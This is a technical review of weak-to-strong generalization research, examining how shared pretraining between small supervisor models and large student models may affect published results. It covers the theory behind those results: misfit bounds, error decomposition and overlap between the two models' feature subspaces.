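# Shared pretraining between weak supervisors and strong students in weak-to-strong experiments

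## The experimental setup and what models of one family have in common

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a more capable model, trained on labels from a less capable one, becomes more accurate than the model that labelled its training data. Researchers study it because people increasingly have to judge the work of AI systems that are better at the task than they are. Human supervision is hard to study directly in those cases because nobody has reliable answers to check against. Researchers therefore replace the human with a small language model and the superhuman system with a large one, and use tasks with known answers.

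In weak-to-strong experiments, a small model supervising a large one stands in for a human supervising an AI system. The two models usually come from the same developer's series, with the same training text and much the same design, but a human and an AI system are not related in that way. Whether this difference matters depends on how the experiment works and what the two models have in common.

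### Three training runs

A language model is a large network whose numerical weights start out random. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights over trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) so that the model gets better at predicting each next token. This gives the model its general command of language and its knowledge of the world. Finetuning is a second, much shorter round of training that starts from the pretrained weights and uses examples of one task, such as questions paired with correct answers.

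The standard experiment comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, built it from three finetuning runs:

1. They finetuned a small pretrained model on correct labels and then used it to label a fresh set of examples. This model is the weak supervisor, and its predictions are the weak labels.
2. They finetuned a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
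3. They finetuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, a measure of what the student could have done with perfect supervision.

They ran the experiments on 22 language datasets, all recast as yes-or-no questions, on chess puzzles where the model has to find the best first move, and on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of two answers a person will prefer.

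The student is trained to reproduce the weak labels, mistakes included, so a student that did this perfectly would only match its supervisor. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better because the weak labels would only have to indicate which task is wanted, eliciting relevant knowledge that the large model already has from pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this emphasis on pretraining by analysing a simplified mathematical model in which earlier work had shown that learning from a random start fails. It proves that the student can surpass its supervisor if pretraining has already placed it in a favourable region near the solution. The student's performance then improves for a while and levels off at a limit set by the supervisor's bias.

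### Performance gap recovered

To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 12 points out of a possible 20, so the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if every label had been correct. A student that falls below its supervisor gets a negative score.

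When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow, small changes in the student's score have a large effect on the PGR. If the supervisor scores 78% and the ceiling is 80%, a one-point change in the student's score moves the PGR by 0.5. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, ran the experiment on 25 datasets and excluded four because all three models were nearly perfect on them, which left no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on the other 21.

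In the original 2023 experiments, a GPT-4 student with a very weak supervisor typically recovered about half the gap on the language tasks. Adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. On reward modelling, the plain method usually recovered only about 10%. On chess, recovery ranged from almost nothing with the smallest supervisors to above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. People often cite these figures as evidence about how human supervision of stronger systems might go, so it matters which models produced them.

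### "GPT-2-level" is not GPT-2

Burns and colleagues use "GPT-2-level" to describe how capable their weakest supervisors are. These supervisors are much smaller than GPT-4 but share its general architecture and pretraining dataset. According to the paper's first footnote, this is true of all the models in the study, which do not include GPT-2 (the model OpenAI released in 2019), GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

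The series spans seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, so the largest model took roughly ten million times as much computation as the smallest. Despite this difference in scale, the two models have similar origins. The footnote covers only architecture and data. It doesn't cover, for instance, the order in which the models received the data or whether any small model learned from a larger one's outputs.

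### What two models can have in common

Pretraining lineage here means everything that connects two models from before finetuning. Two models can share some components of it and not others. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varies initial weights, data order, training corpus, model size and architecture in experiments on how one model picks up another's traits. Lineage also includes the tokenizer and direct descent of one model from another.

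The most obvious shared component is the training data. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), all models in Alibaba's open Qwen3 series, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion weights, were pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens of text. (Model names usually include the number of weights, so "8B" means eight billion.) Other series use common sources but train the small models on much less text. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024), the 27B model was trained on 13 trillion tokens, the 9B model on 8 trillion and the 2B model on only 2 trillion. The 2B model therefore missed most of the text used to train the 27B model, even if all of its own text came from the same pool.

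Training data can also link models that look unrelated. The Qwen developers used the previous generation, Qwen2.5, to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code for Qwen3's training set, so the newer models may share the older ones' tendencies. Separate developers also use the same public corpora. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained their models on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and they list GPT-J, OPT and Megatron-Turing NLG among the other models that drew on it.

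Most developers don't control data order across model sizes, but Pythia's developers did. Its models range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and all were trained on the same text in the same order with the same batch size, so at any given step the smallest and largest had been trained on identical data.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pretrained nine more copies of Pythia at each of five sizes, up to 410 million weights, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They measured how well the copies' answers to multiple-choice questions agreed using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 when two models always give the same answer. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 very early in training and then settled at about 0.5, a moderate level. So models with the same size, data and design still answer many questions differently. These models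 are very small, though, and kappa counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, so the figure doesn't measure shared mistakes.

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a model processes it. Developers tend to use the same tokenizer across a whole series of models and sometimes beyond it. Gemma 2, for example, shares its tokenizer with Google's proprietary Gemini models. A shared tokenizer matters a lot when one model learns from another's token-by-token predictions. For pairs from different families, Tang and colleagues had to restrict this training to the tokens on which both tokenizers agreed. A shared tokenizer matters less for weak labels on a yes-or-no question, where the student receives only a single probability from the supervisor.

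Architecture is the general design of the network, so two models can have the same architecture but very different dimensions. The smallest Pythia model has 6 layers with a width of 512, and the largest has 36 layers with a width of 5,120. Models of different sizes cannot start from identical weights, because their tables of weights have different shapes and cannot be matched entry by entry. Findings about models that start from the same weights therefore do not apply directly to a small supervisor and a large student.

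### Small models made from large ones

A developer can get around that last restriction by making the small model from the large one. This has become common in open-weight families, whose weights anyone can download. The two main techniques are distillation and pruning, and developers often combine them.

Distillation changes what the small model learns to predict. In ordinary pretraining the target at each position is the token that actually came next. In distillation the target is a larger model's full list of probabilities for what might come next. For *Gemma 2*, the developers adjusted the small model to make this sum as low as possible:

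$$L = -\sum_{v} p_{\text{large}}(v \mid c)\,\log p_{\text{small}}(v \mid c)$$

Here $c$ is the text so far, $v$ runs over the possible next tokens, $p_{\text{large}}$ is the large model's probability for each and $p_{\text{small}}$ the small model's. The sum is lowest when the two sets of probabilities coincide. (The usual vocabulary here is confusing: in distillation the large model is the "teacher" and the small one the "student", the reverse of their roles in a weak-to-strong experiment.)

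If a training text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", ordinary training pushes the small model to predict only "Canberra" after "is". If the large model gives "Canberra" 70% and "Sydney" 25%, distillation pushes the small model towards the same split, so it learns the large model's misplaced probability on "Sydney" along with the correct answer. Distillation also improved ability in Google DeepMind's own test, where a 2B model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks when trained from scratch and 67.7 when distilled from a 7B model.

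In pruning, a developer removes the parts of a trained network that seem to contribute least and keeps training the rest. Meta made the 1B and 3B text models in *Llama 3.2* (2024) by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. It then used distillation to recover lost performance, with the predictions of both the 8B and 70B models as targets.

Mistral took the method further in *Ministral 3* (2026), starting from Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion weights. The developers made a 14B model by removing the layers that changed their input least, narrowing the remaining layers and trimming their feedforward blocks. They trained it to match the original's predictions, pruned the result to 8B, trained again, and repeated the procedure to reach 3B, using the 24B model as the distillation target at every stage. Every Ministral 3 model therefore inherited weights from the 24B model and learned to imitate it.

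Practice varies a great deal between model series, even for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further.

| Series | How the smaller base models came about | Tie to the larger models |
|---|---|---|
| *Pythia* | Separate pretraining at every size | Same data, same order |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Pretraining on the common dataset, with no distillation described | Same data and tokenizer |
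| *Gemma 2* | Distillation for 2B and 9B, training from scratch for 27B | Imitation of a larger model |
| *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) | Distillation at every size, 1B to 27B | Imitation of a teacher that Google DeepMind does not name |
| Meta, Llama 3.2 | Pruning from Llama 3.1 8B, then distillation | Inherited weights and imitation |
| *Ministral 3* | Repeated pruning and distillation from a 24B parent | Inherited weights and imitation |

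Llama 3.2 1B was pruned from Llama 3.1 8B, so when it supervises the 8B model, the student gets labels from a model that was once part of it. The relationship is a little less clear in Gemma 2, because Google DeepMind doesn't explicitly identify the teacher of the released models. It does mention a "target distillation from 27B to 9B", which suggests a teacher of the 27B model's size and perhaps that very model. The largest Gemma 3 model was itself distilled, so it probably wasn't the teacher of the smaller ones, assuming that all sizes had the same teacher or similar ones. Qwen3 base models share pretraining data, but none is reported to derive from another. After pretraining, however, the Qwen developers distilled most of the smaller chat models from Qwen3-32B or the 235B flagship. Burns and colleagues avoided this complication by using base models throughout.

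In the literature, all of these would count as same-family pairs because the supervisor and student come from one developer's series. The label covers both pairs that share only training text and pairs whose supervisor is partly a compressed copy of a larger model. How a model was made does not determine how it behaves, so the second kind of pair may not have more mistakes in common than the first, though that would be natural to expect. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the Ministral 3B base model scores 60.1 and its 24B parent scores 55.8, so the parent would not qualify as the strong student on that task.

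The alternative is a cross-family pair, in which the two models come from different series. EleutherAI's experiment used Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Meta's Llama 3 8B. Neither model in such a pair is a pruned version of the other, and they usually have different tokenizers, but they may still share training data. Pythia and OPT, for example, are separate families that were both trained on data from the Pile. Cross-family experiments are therefore better read as reducing what the supervisor and student share than as eliminating it.

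### Too hopeful, too gloomy, or neither

A human supervisor has none of these ties to the student, such as a shared tokenizer, a shared pretraining run, or an origin as a cut-down version of a larger network. The two are still connected, because human writing makes up most of what the models learn from. Burns and colleagues list two relevant limitations of their setup. Human errors may be easier for a future model to imitate than a small model's errors are for today's students, and the pretraining text of today's students already contains human-level answers to many of the tasks.

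Shared lineage could bias the results in either direction. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) summarises the theory as follows: a student takes over the supervisor's errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest. If common pretraining gives both models similar internal features, the student may be able to represent more of the supervisor's errors. Human errors might then be easier to filter out, and the published gains would understate the gains from human supervision. But the same similarity could help the student. A supervisor trained on the same text may draw much the same distinctions within a task as the student does, so that even its faulty labels point towards something the student has already learned. Human labels might rest on distinctions that the student never formed, and then the published gains would overstate the gains from human supervision. Lineage may also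 matter little compared with the difference in capability, or the two effects may roughly cancel.

One way to find out is to replace the supervisor with an equally accurate one from another family, while keeping the student and the task fixed. The supervisor's score and the ceiling in the PGR formula then stay the same, so any change in PGR has to come from what the student learned from the new labels.

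## Theory that explains the gain by disagreement with the supervisor

A student can outperform its supervisor only by disagreeing with some of the weak labels. On yes-or-no questions, each disagreement either corrects the supervisor or adds a new mistake, so the gain in accuracy equals the corrections minus the new mistakes. The first theorems about this gain give conditions under which it is guaranteed to be at least as large as the disagreement. They also show where shared pretraining could matter, because the outcome depends on which of the supervisor's mistakes the student can copy.

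### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues measured how often students and supervisors gave the same answer on test questions. With ordinary finetuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's own accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 60% of questions and the student agrees with it on 75%, the student must repeat its mistakes on at least 15% of questions. Students copied some mistakes in all three settings (language tasks, chess and reward modelling).

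Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did. This was unexpected because a larger network has more capacity to fit any labels, and every student was trained to match the supervisor. Burns and colleagues suggested that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when finetuning data is limited.

Copying also increased during training. On reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks. This isn't possible in practice because finding that moment requires the correct labels.

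The confidence term that raised PGR to nearly 80% on the language tasks also reduced the copying. With it, the student minimised

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

where CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of mismatch between probabilities, $f$ is the student's prediction, $f_w$ is the weak label and $\hat f$ is the student's own prediction rounded to yes or no. The weight $\alpha$ started at 0 and rose to 0.75 for the largest students, so late in training they were mostly reinforcing their own answers. Agreement with the supervisor fell, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on.

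In these 2023 results, less copying goes with larger gains, partly for arithmetic reasons. The results do not show how much gain a given amount of disagreement guarantees.

### The misfit theorem

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) explains the student's gain over its weak supervisor for regression, where the model predicts a number such as an essay's grade. In the paper's setup, the pretrained network converts each input into a list of features. Finetuning leaves these features fixed and fits only a final layer on top of them, so the student can learn only functions that this layer can compute from the features.

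They measured error as the average squared difference from the truth, and misfit as the average squared difference between the trained student's outputs and the weak labels. Their first theorem is

$$\text{student error} \;\le\; \text{supervisor error} - \text{misfit}$$

It requires three conditions:

1. The set of functions available to the student is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. A final linear layer satisfies this.
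2. The set contains the true function, so the student could represent the target perfectly.
3. Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the weak labels.

There is no condition on the supervisor, which can have any architecture and any pretraining.

The proof treats functions as points in a space where the squared distance between two functions is their average squared difference. Let $t$ be the truth, $w$ the weak labels and $s$ the trained student. The third condition implies that $s$ is the projection of $w$ onto the student's set, which is the point in that set nearest to $w$.

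1. Move from $s$ a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards $t$. The new point, $s+\tau(t-s)$, is still in the set because the set is convex and contains both ends.
2. The new point can't be closer to $w$ than $s$ is, so $\|w-s-\tau(t-s)\|^2 \ge \|w-s\|^2$.
3. Expanding the left side and cancelling gives $-2\tau\langle w-s,\,t-s\rangle + \tau^2\|t-s\|^2 \ge 0$. Dividing by $\tau$ and letting it shrink to zero leaves $\langle w-s,\,t-s\rangle \le 0$. Geometrically, the angle at $s$ between the directions to $w$ and $t$ is at least a right angle.
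4. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the opposite side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two: $\|w-t\|^2 \ge \|w-s\|^2 + \|s-t\|^2$.

The three terms in the last line are the supervisor's error, the misfit and the student's error, so rearranging them gives the theorem. Under its conditions, moving away from the weak labels to the nearest available function always reduces the average error.

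### Relaxing the conditions

Real students rarely satisfy the conditions exactly. The second theorem in the paper allows for a target that the student can only approximate and for a finite number $n$ of weak labels:

$$\text{student error} \le \text{supervisor error} - \text{misfit} + O(\sqrt{\varepsilon}) + O\!\left(\frac{C}{n}\right)^{1/4} + O\!\left(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error that would remain after perfect training on correct labels, $C$ measures how complex the student's set of functions is, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The last two terms are fourth roots, so they shrink slowly as the number of labels grows. The $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ term doesn't shrink with more data, and it can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is small. With a supervisor error of 0.20 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, one of the terms it stands for in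 the proof, $2\sqrt{\varepsilon \times \text{supervisor error}}$, is already about 0.09.

Most weak-to-strong experiments use classification and cross-entropy instead of squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the first theorem to a broad class of losses called Bregman divergences, which have a similar geometry of projections. For classification their result is

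$$\text{CE}(\text{truth}, \text{student}) \le \text{CE}(\text{truth}, \text{supervisor}) - \text{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{supervisor})$$

averaged over inputs. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, now serves as the misfit. If the student gives "yes" a probability $p$ and the weak label gives it $q$, the divergence is $p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$. The order matters: a student at 0.9 and a label at 0.5 give about 0.37, and swapping them gives about 0.51.

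The theorem requires the student to minimise the version of the KL divergence with its own prediction first. Standard finetuning minimises the other version, so the theorem does not directly cover the OpenAI experiments. The theorem also assumes that the set of functions the student can learn is convex, but averaging the probabilities of two ordinary classifiers usually gives a function that no single classifier of that type can produce. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore let the student average $k$ classifiers, which adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. Finally, the guarantee is for loss, and a lower loss usually but not always brings higher accuracy.

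In their language experiments, GPT-2 supervised the three larger GPT-2 models on four datasets. As the student grew, its misfit with the supervisor rose and its test loss fell. Burns and colleagues had also found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors.

### What a related supervisor could pass on

The theorem holds whether or not the supervisor and student are related, so shared pretraining can affect the result only through the kind of errors the supervisor makes. This is easiest to see when the student's function space consists of all linear combinations of its features, because the supervisor's error then splits into two parts. One part lies inside that space, so the student can reproduce it. The other is orthogonal to the space, so it has no correlation with anything the student can build. The squared sizes of the two parts add up to the supervisor's squared error.

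Projecting the supervisor's labels onto the student's space keeps the part of the supervisor's error that lies inside that space and removes the part outside it. If the student can represent the target, the part that remains is the student's error, and the part removed is the misfit, meaning the student's disagreement with the supervisor.

Suppose two supervisors each have an error of 0.20. One shares the student's pretraining, and most of its error lies inside the student's space. The other is unrelated to the student, and most of its error lies outside it. The error figure is illustrative.

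| | Related supervisor | Unrelated supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Part inside the student's space | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Part orthogonal to it (the misfit) | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Student error | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Share of the gap recovered | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The last row applies the PGR formula to squared error, with a ceiling error of zero because the student can represent the target. The two supervisors are equally accurate, but the student recovers almost four times as much of the gap with the unrelated one. If real models behaved this way, experiments within one model family would understate the gain from an unrelated supervisor.

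The example assumes that more of a supervisor's error lies inside the student's space when the two models are related. This is plausible if they learned similar features from the same text, but the theorem does not support it. A large model's features may be rich enough to reproduce an unrelated supervisor's errors too, including a human supervisor's.

Li and Cai proved that a supervisor's total error does not determine how much of that error falls outside the student's space. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average error of 5 in two hypothetical cases, and the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels. When most of the supervisors' error falls outside the student's space, the student ends with an error of 3. In the other case, it ends with an error of 6, which is worse than its supervisors' average.

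### Shared errors and simulatable errors

Shared pretraining can affect two kinds of error that are easy to confuse. Shared errors are mistakes that the supervisor makes and the student would also make, even after finetuning on correct labels. For example, both models might have learned the same false statement from their pretraining text. Simulatable errors are the supervisor's mistakes that the student can learn to reproduce from the weak labels, including ones it would never make otherwise.

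A supervisor might always name a country's largest city as its capital. A strong student may have learned that Australia's capital is Canberra, but it has also learned which cities are large. After enough labels that give Sydney or Istanbul as the capital, it can learn to answer by size, and so simulate the supervisor's error without having the same misconception.

The theorem concerns simulatable errors. Its second condition rules out shared errors, because it implies that a student trained on correct labels would make no errors. Shared and simulatable errors also affect PGR differently. There is no gap to recover on a question that the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all get wrong, but the student loses part of the gap when it copies a mistake that the ceiling model avoids. Comparing the answers of two models that have had no weak-to-strong training can therefore reveal shared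 errors, but it provides less evidence of what one could learn to copy from the other.

Burns and colleagues tested the effect of simulatable errors directly, using features that a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 series produced for SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor was a linear classifier that could use only some of these features, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce anything the supervisor did, and it gained little. They then made labels as accurate as the supervisor's by flipping correct labels at random. The student could not predict these errors and became substantially more accurate than its labels.

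A third version used a supervisor with 300 features and added random noise to its labels. The student was roughly as accurate as the supervisor without the noise. It removed the errors it couldn't represent and kept the rest, much as the projection argument implies.

The first version resembles an extreme case of shared lineage, because the student had every feature the supervisor used. It still differs greatly from a real small model, which has its own features even when it comes from the same family as the student.

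Supervisors can also be easy to imitate for reasons unrelated to pretraining. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. To imitate the supervisor, the student only had to read that sentence. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002, and with the confidence term it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. These students had the same pretraining as before, so the drop came entirely from how easy the labels were to copy.

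The idea of a fixed function space is harder to apply to language models, because ordinary finetuning changes the whole network. With unlimited data, a large enough student could learn to reproduce almost any supervisor, and the misfit and the gain would both disappear. In practice, what a student can reproduce depends on its features, the amount of data and the length of training. This may be why larger students copied fewer mistakes despite their greater capacity. Pretraining could have made the correct answer easier for them to learn than the supervisor's particular errors, although the agreement results don't establish that.

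### When disagreement does not mean improvement

Researchers can measure misfit only after training the student. Charikar and colleagues proposed using it at that point to choose among students with different supervisors, by picking the one with the smallest supervisor error minus misfit. This also requires some correct labels to estimate the supervisor's true error. To predict whether a related or an unrelated supervisor will work better, researchers need a measurement they can make before training.

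High misfit can also mean that the student has learned badly. If the supervisor makes no mistakes but the student's features are too poor to represent the task, the student will disagree with the supervisor's labels and be wrong each time. Charikar and colleagues demonstrated this in their synthetic experiments by having the better model supervise the worse one. The misfit then matched the loss in accuracy almost as closely as it had matched the gain when the weaker model was the supervisor.

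Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, made the distinction explicit with a version of the inequality that does not require a convex set or a representable target. They treat the supervisor as one of many that could have come out of training, for instance with a different sample of data. Given a particular trained student, one can in principle average the predictions of all the supervisors that might have produced it. For squared error, the misfit then splits exactly:

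$$\text{misfit} = \text{spread of supervisors around their average} + \text{distance from the student to that average}$$

The gain equals the misfit when the second part is zero. Otherwise, the inequality has an extra term that can cancel some or all of the guaranteed gain. The ideal student would therefore ignore what is specific to any one supervisor and match the average of all supervisors.

Averaging supervisors' labels removes errors that vary between supervisors, but not errors that all of them make. If every supervisor starts from the same pretrained model, mistakes from that model's pretraining may well survive. Xu and colleagues finetuned several copies of one small model on separate portions of the data and averaged their labels. This lowered the student's test loss, mainly by reducing variance, but bias made up a much larger part of the loss. All their supervisor-student pairs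 came from within the GPT-2 or Qwen series, so they did not test whether supervisors from different families would have helped more.

Their theory also doesn't explain why larger students disagree more. In the regression example they solved in full, the misfit falls towards a fixed positive value as the student grows. But Burns and colleagues found that disagreement increases with student size, as did Mulgund and Pabbaraju. The difference may arise because the example uses random features and has no counterpart to pretraining.

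The guarantee weakens further when the student can't represent the target. Li and Cai constructed two cases with the same inputs, weak labels and trained student, but different targets. The misfit is 1 in both cases, but the student's error is 3 lower than its supervisor's in one and 1 higher in the other. No one could distinguish the two cases from unlabelled data, however much they had.

Charikar and colleagues reported results for eight supervisors on each of three datasets of molecular properties. On Lipop, which concerns how readily molecules dissolve in fats, the best student had an error of 1.07, while the bound, supervisor error minus misfit, was 0.90. The student's error was above the bound in all 24 cases across the three datasets, so the gain was always smaller than the misfit. On ESOL, a solubility dataset, the bound was negative for four of the eight supervisors, although a squared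 error cannot be negative. The paper attributes this to the extra error terms in the second theorem.

The misfit was still useful for ranking students. The student with the smallest bound was the most accurate on Lipop and ESOL, but not on the third dataset, FreeSolv. Mulgund and Pabbaraju also found that misfit was larger than gain on their real datasets. When they replaced the true answers with the predictions of the best student trained on correct labels, which guaranteed that the student model could represent the target, misfit and gain matched much more closely.

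Whether a student can represent the target depends heavily on its pretraining. Yao and colleagues ran weak-to-strong training on hundreds of pretraining checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo models, and students gained over the supervisor only after enough pretraining. How much pretraining a student has had is separate from how much of it the supervisor shares, and comparisons between model families can easily vary both.

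### How related the models in the experiments were

Charikar and colleagues describe OpenAI's supervisor and student as GPT-2 and GPT-4, and mention GPT-4's much larger pretraining dataset as one reason the two differ. This is a mistake, because the "GPT-2-level" supervisors were not GPT-2 and were pretrained on the same dataset as GPT-4. Readers who rely on this description would think the best-known result in the field came from models with different pretraining data.

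The experiments in the misfit paper itself mostly used closely related models too.

| Task | Strong student | Weak supervisor | What they had in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, exact features | The network that defined the true features | 2-layer network pretrained on tasks built from those features | The supervisor learned from the student's own features |
| Synthetic, both pretrained | 8-layer network | 2-layer network | The same ten pretraining tasks |
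| Synthetic, perturbed | Copy of the true network with a little noise in its weights | Copy with more noise | Descent from one network |
| Molecular properties | MolBERT, 12 layers, 100 passes through the pretraining data | 2-layer versions, 2 passes | The same pretraining pipeline |
| Essay scores | BERT, 110 million weights | Miniature BERT models | One model family |
| French reviews | CamemBERT large | Five smaller CamemBERT models and three FlauBERT models | One family for five supervisors, a different one for three |

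In the synthetic tests, gain and misfit were nearly equal. The supervisors were closely related to the students and still produced clear gains, so a close relationship doesn't by itself let a student simulate all of its supervisor's errors. However, the tests used small networks on artificial tasks and had no unrelated supervisors for comparison.

The experiments on French reviews come closest to comparing supervisors from the student's own model family with supervisors from another, because CamemBERT and FlauBERT are separate families of French language models. Charikar and colleagues plotted all eight supervisors together to check whether gain tracked misfit, and it largely did. They did not match the CamemBERT and FlauBERT supervisors for accuracy, so the plot can't show whether a student gains more from a supervisor in its own family or from one in the other.

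## Theory that explains the gain by differences in features

The misfit theorem relates a student's gain to its disagreement with the weak labels, which researchers can measure only after training. Other theories start from the features the two models learned in pretraining. These theories are more directly relevant to shared pretraining, because models that learned from the same text probably have more features in common. Researchers can also, in principle, compare those features before any weak-to-strong training.

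Some theoretical results imply that a student inherits its supervisor's errors through the features they share, while others imply that a student does best when the supervisor has as many of the student's features as possible. This apparent conflict mostly disappears once noise in the supervisor's training labels is distinguished from gaps in what the supervisor can represent.

### Overlap between feature subspaces

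Finetuning a pretrained network on a task tends to use only a few directions in its feature space. The number of these directions is called the intrinsic dimension. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, treat finetuning as linear regression within these directions, with intrinsic dimension $d_w$ for the supervisor and $d_s$ for the student.

Their measure of what the two models have in common is the correlation dimension:

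$$d_{sw} = \sum_i \cos^2\theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the supervisor's directions and the student's. If the two sets are at right angles, $d_{sw}$ is 0. If one set lies entirely inside the other, $d_{sw}$ equals the smaller of the two dimensions. A student with 20 directions, each at 45° to the supervisor's, would have a correlation dimension of 10, because the squared cosine of 45° is one half.

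The supervisor trains on $n$ labelled examples, whose labels are correct on average but contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. It then labels $N$ new examples for the student. With only $n$ noisy labels to learn from, the supervisor's predictions depend partly on chance, and the error that results is its variance. Dong and colleagues showed that

$$\text{supervisor variance} \approx \sigma^2\,\frac{d_w}{n}$$

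$$\text{student variance} \approx \sigma^2\left[\frac{d_{sw}}{n} + \frac{d_s}{N}\cdot\frac{d_w-d_{sw}}{n}\right]$$

The exact version, for Gaussian features, has $n-d_w-1$ in place of $n$ in both formulas.

Suppose the supervisor uses 100 directions and the student 20, with 1,000 labelled examples, 10,000 weak labels and $\sigma^2 = 1$.

| | Overlap of 18 | Overlap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor variance | 0.1 | 0.1 |
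| Student variance from shared directions | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Student variance from the supervisor's other directions | 0.00016 | 0.0002 |
| Student variance in total | 0.0182 | 0.0022 |
| PGR | 0.83 | above 0.99 |

The PGR figures use a ceiling of $d_s/(N+n)$, or about 0.0018, which is the variance of a student trained on the original labels of all 11,000 examples.

The lower overlap cuts the student's error by a factor of eight, but PGR rises by only about 0.16 because, even with an overlap of 18, most of the supervisor's noise lies in directions that the student doesn't use. Dong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that stronger pretrained models need fewer directions for a task. If so, a student could recover most of the gap from a closely related supervisor simply because the student represents the task more compactly. The gain disappears only when the supervisor's directions all lie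 within the student's, because then $d_{sw}$ equals $d_w$ and the two variances are equal.

### Why noise in shared features survives

Dong and colleagues illustrate the difference with the task of identifying a car's make from a photograph. The supervisor relies on the car's design, which takes many features to describe, while the student relies on the logo, which takes few.

Suppose some mislabeled training photographs happened to teach the supervisor to rely too heavily on the shape of the headlights. A student that also represents headlight shape will find the same false link throughout the weak labels. Adding more weak labels doesn't remove the link, because it is just as consistent in 10,000 labels as in 1,000.

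A student that represents only the logo can't learn the link. If headlight shape is unrelated to the logo, the supervisor's errors raise the labels of some cars with a given logo and lower those of others. The student's fit averages over these errors, and only a fraction $d_s/N$ of their variance remains. In the example above, that fraction is 20/10,000, or 1/500.

Like the projection argument, this theory divides errors into those inside the student's space and those outside it, but here the features of the two pretrained models determine how large each part is. The theory therefore predicts that, among supervisors with the same intrinsic dimension and number of labels, those with less in common with the student should produce larger gains.

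### Tests on image and language models

In simulations with $d_s = 100$ and $d_w = 200$, Dong and colleagues set the overlap to 10, 50 or 90, and PGR was higher when the overlap was lower. With an overlap of 90, the student still beat its supervisor, but it did worse than a copy of the student trained directly on the $n$ original labels. When they reduced the label noise until it was no larger than the models' representation error, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor.

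They also ran three tests on real data, each with one fixed student and several supervisors.

| Task | Student | Supervisors | $d_s$ | $d_w$ | Reported $d_{sw}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating age from photographs of faces | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Five ResNet models | 443 | 150 to 615 | 130 to 355 |
| Classifying coloured handwritten digits | DINOv2-S14 | Four ResNet models | 28 | 117 to 128 | 1.7 to 7.1 |
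| Judging the sentiment of film reviews | ELECTRA-base | Four BERT models | 700 | 4,000 to 8,500 | 8.5 to 81 |

They trained only a final layer on frozen features for the image tasks, but finetuned whole networks for the film reviews with the confidence term from the OpenAI experiments. In all three tests, PGR tended to be higher when $d_{sw}$ was a smaller fraction of $d_w$. On the face photographs, PGR rose with the number of weak labels, with diminishing returns, and fell as the supervisor's training set grew.

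In every test, the supervisors came from a different model family than the student. The tests therefore compare cross-family pairs only with each other, and they don't show what happens when the supervisor and student share a family.

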